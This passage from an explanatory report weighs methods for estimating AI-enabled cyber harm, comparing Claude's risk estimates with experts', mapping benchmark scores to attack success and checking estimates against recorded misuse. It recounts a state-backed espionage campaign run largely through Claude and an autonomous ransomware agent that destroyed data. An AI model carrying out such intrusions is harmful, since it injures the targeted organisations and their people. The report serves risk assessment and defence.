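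The human experts expected a much larger increase in total losses than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Claude's estimates of the probabilities of the steps were within 6 percent of the experts' on average. The disagreement was mostly about quantities such as the number of groups and the damage, for which Claude's estimates were up to 70 percent lower. The experts also disagreed most with one another about these quantities, and demonstrations provide the least evidence about them.

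Some of the detailed results look doubtful. Expected losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Claude's explanation was that current AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. But Claude also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average when the baseline has a long upper tail, so the method probably caused part of the fall.

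Claude's largest estimated increase with the AI of late 2025 was for invoice fraud by amateurs, because it expected AI to help them write personalised emails and research their victims. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had warned against this kind of reasoning, since better emails don't increase fraud if something else is holding it back. Resilience's account of 2026 gives some support to Claude's estimate, but not enough to show how large the increase is.

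Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities and that defenders don't respond. Both assumptions raise the estimates. However, their "current" AI predates Mythos Preview, so the middle column describes weaker models than those available now.

### From a benchmark score to real success

The weakest part of the method is the step from a benchmark score to the chance that a real attack succeeds. No data link the two directly, so the experts had to judge, for example, how much an AI that can solve a certain puzzle would help a ransomware group move through a company's network.

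Even describing the AI's ability was difficult. Murray and colleagues ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. The best system they knew of, OpenAI's o3 running in a coding agent, had solved five, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. To convert this into a single level, they added the ranks, which gives 113, and found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks total no more than 113. That run is tasks 1 to 14. The experts were estimating the effect of an AI that can solve the 14 easiest tasks, although o3 had solved only two of those and three much harder ones. An attacker who needed the skill behind the 41st task would get more help from o3 than this level implies, and one who needed several easy skills might get less.

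The benchmarks also have little bearing on some of the terms. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to inform the estimate for ransom negotiations because some of its tasks involve encryption, which might affect a victim's willingness to pay. Several of the human experts found it hard to draw any conclusion about negotiation from such tasks. When estimating the number of groups, some experts noted that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation may not be technical. LockBit, a large operation, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and technical help from AI doesn't remove that barrier. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old, published ransomware code.

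The ExploitGym results suggest that no fixed conversion from benchmark score to attack success would work, since standard defences stopped all of the weakest models' attacks but not all of Mythos Preview's. A direct test would run models with a wide range of benchmark scores against the same defended networks and check how well the scores predict success. Murray and colleagues would prefer controlled studies of attackers with and without AI, but note that these are expensive, sometimes impossible and limited to existing models.

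*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the team's post on the forum LessWrong, led to an argument about whether to split the question into parts. A commenter proposed describing a new model to experts in detail and asking them to estimate the annual damage directly. The experts could then account for more attackers taking up a profitable crime, or for companies spending more on defence as losses grow. The team's calculation leaves out both effects because it treats the terms as independent. The commenter also thought that agreement on narrow questions could hide disagreement about the total.

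The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that people asked for a total may be imagining different attacks. Dividing up the estimate also shows where the risk comes from, which helps in choosing what to fix. But the team agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and it hopes to compare its totals with direct estimates. That would be useful because a large difference would suggest that the calculation leaves out something the experts consider important.

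Estimating harm from a demonstrated capability can be easier when the capability is narrower. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers software that spreads by itself and destroys data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. It identifies the main bottleneck as developing exploits that work on widely used software, need no action from the user and give the attacker extensive control. Testers can test for this ability directly instead of inferring it from a general score.

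GovAI then asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if this ability became widely available. Under that assumption, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. These estimates are conditional on many attackers having the ability, so a forecaster would still have to estimate how likely that is. The respondents also disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most.

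### Checking estimates against recorded misuse

Records of actual misuse can correct these estimates, though they rarely cover all four terms. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to run an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The group got into a small number of them, and Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Unusually, the report gives the approximate number of targets as well as the successes. But it doesn't show what the group would have achieved without Claude, and one campaign is weak evidence of how many other groups are doing the same.

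The case is evidence against the idea that AI mostly hinders skilled spies, because a group that left most of its work to a model evidently found it useful enough to continue. The campaign doesn't refute Claude's estimate for state espionage, which concerned a different operation, the theft of weapons designs by an elite unit.

By 2026, criminals were reportedly doing something similar. Resilience describes a July report by the security company Sysdig on a ransomware operation that went from reconnaissance to data destruction with no human operator. When one step failed, the agent corrected it in 31 seconds. Such an attack can therefore happen outside a laboratory. But Resilience adds that none of its insurance claims came from the half-year's largest AI attacks, and that its customers' losses still came mainly from human error.

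A lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. A developer can monitor its own service but not an open-weight model on someone else's computer. Victims don't always disclose attacks, and they may not know whether the intruder used AI. Changes in detection can also look like changes in misuse. If there were 200 AI-assisted attacks every year and investigators recognised 10 percent of them in one year and 20 percent in the next, reported cases would double from 20 to 40 without any increase in attacks. Reports can also overstate AI's effect, because some attackers who used a model would have succeeded without it.

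The models behind recorded attacks are often weaker than those in the latest demonstrations. The campaign that Anthropic reported took place months before Mythos Preview existed. Attackers who relied on open-weight models in the first half of 2026 were using models roughly as capable as closed models released four to seven months earlier, mostly in the second half of 2025. Resilience's claims for that half-year are therefore better evidence about models of that generation than about Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra. A fair check compares losses in a given period with the models that attackers could use at the time.

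Murray and colleagues suggest reviewing a risk model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but recorded losses don't change. Smaller effects would be hard to see. According to surveys by the security company Sophos, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, and average recovery costs nearly halved. If AI had increased the harm from ransomware 2.5-fold over the same period, ordinary swings of this size could have hidden much of the increase.

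The absence of recent biological weapons attacks limits how high the past rate can have been. Twenty years without an attack, for example, would be unlikely if attacks averaged more than about one every seven years. But that limit reflects the tools attackers had during those years, and it could be too low once they have better ones.
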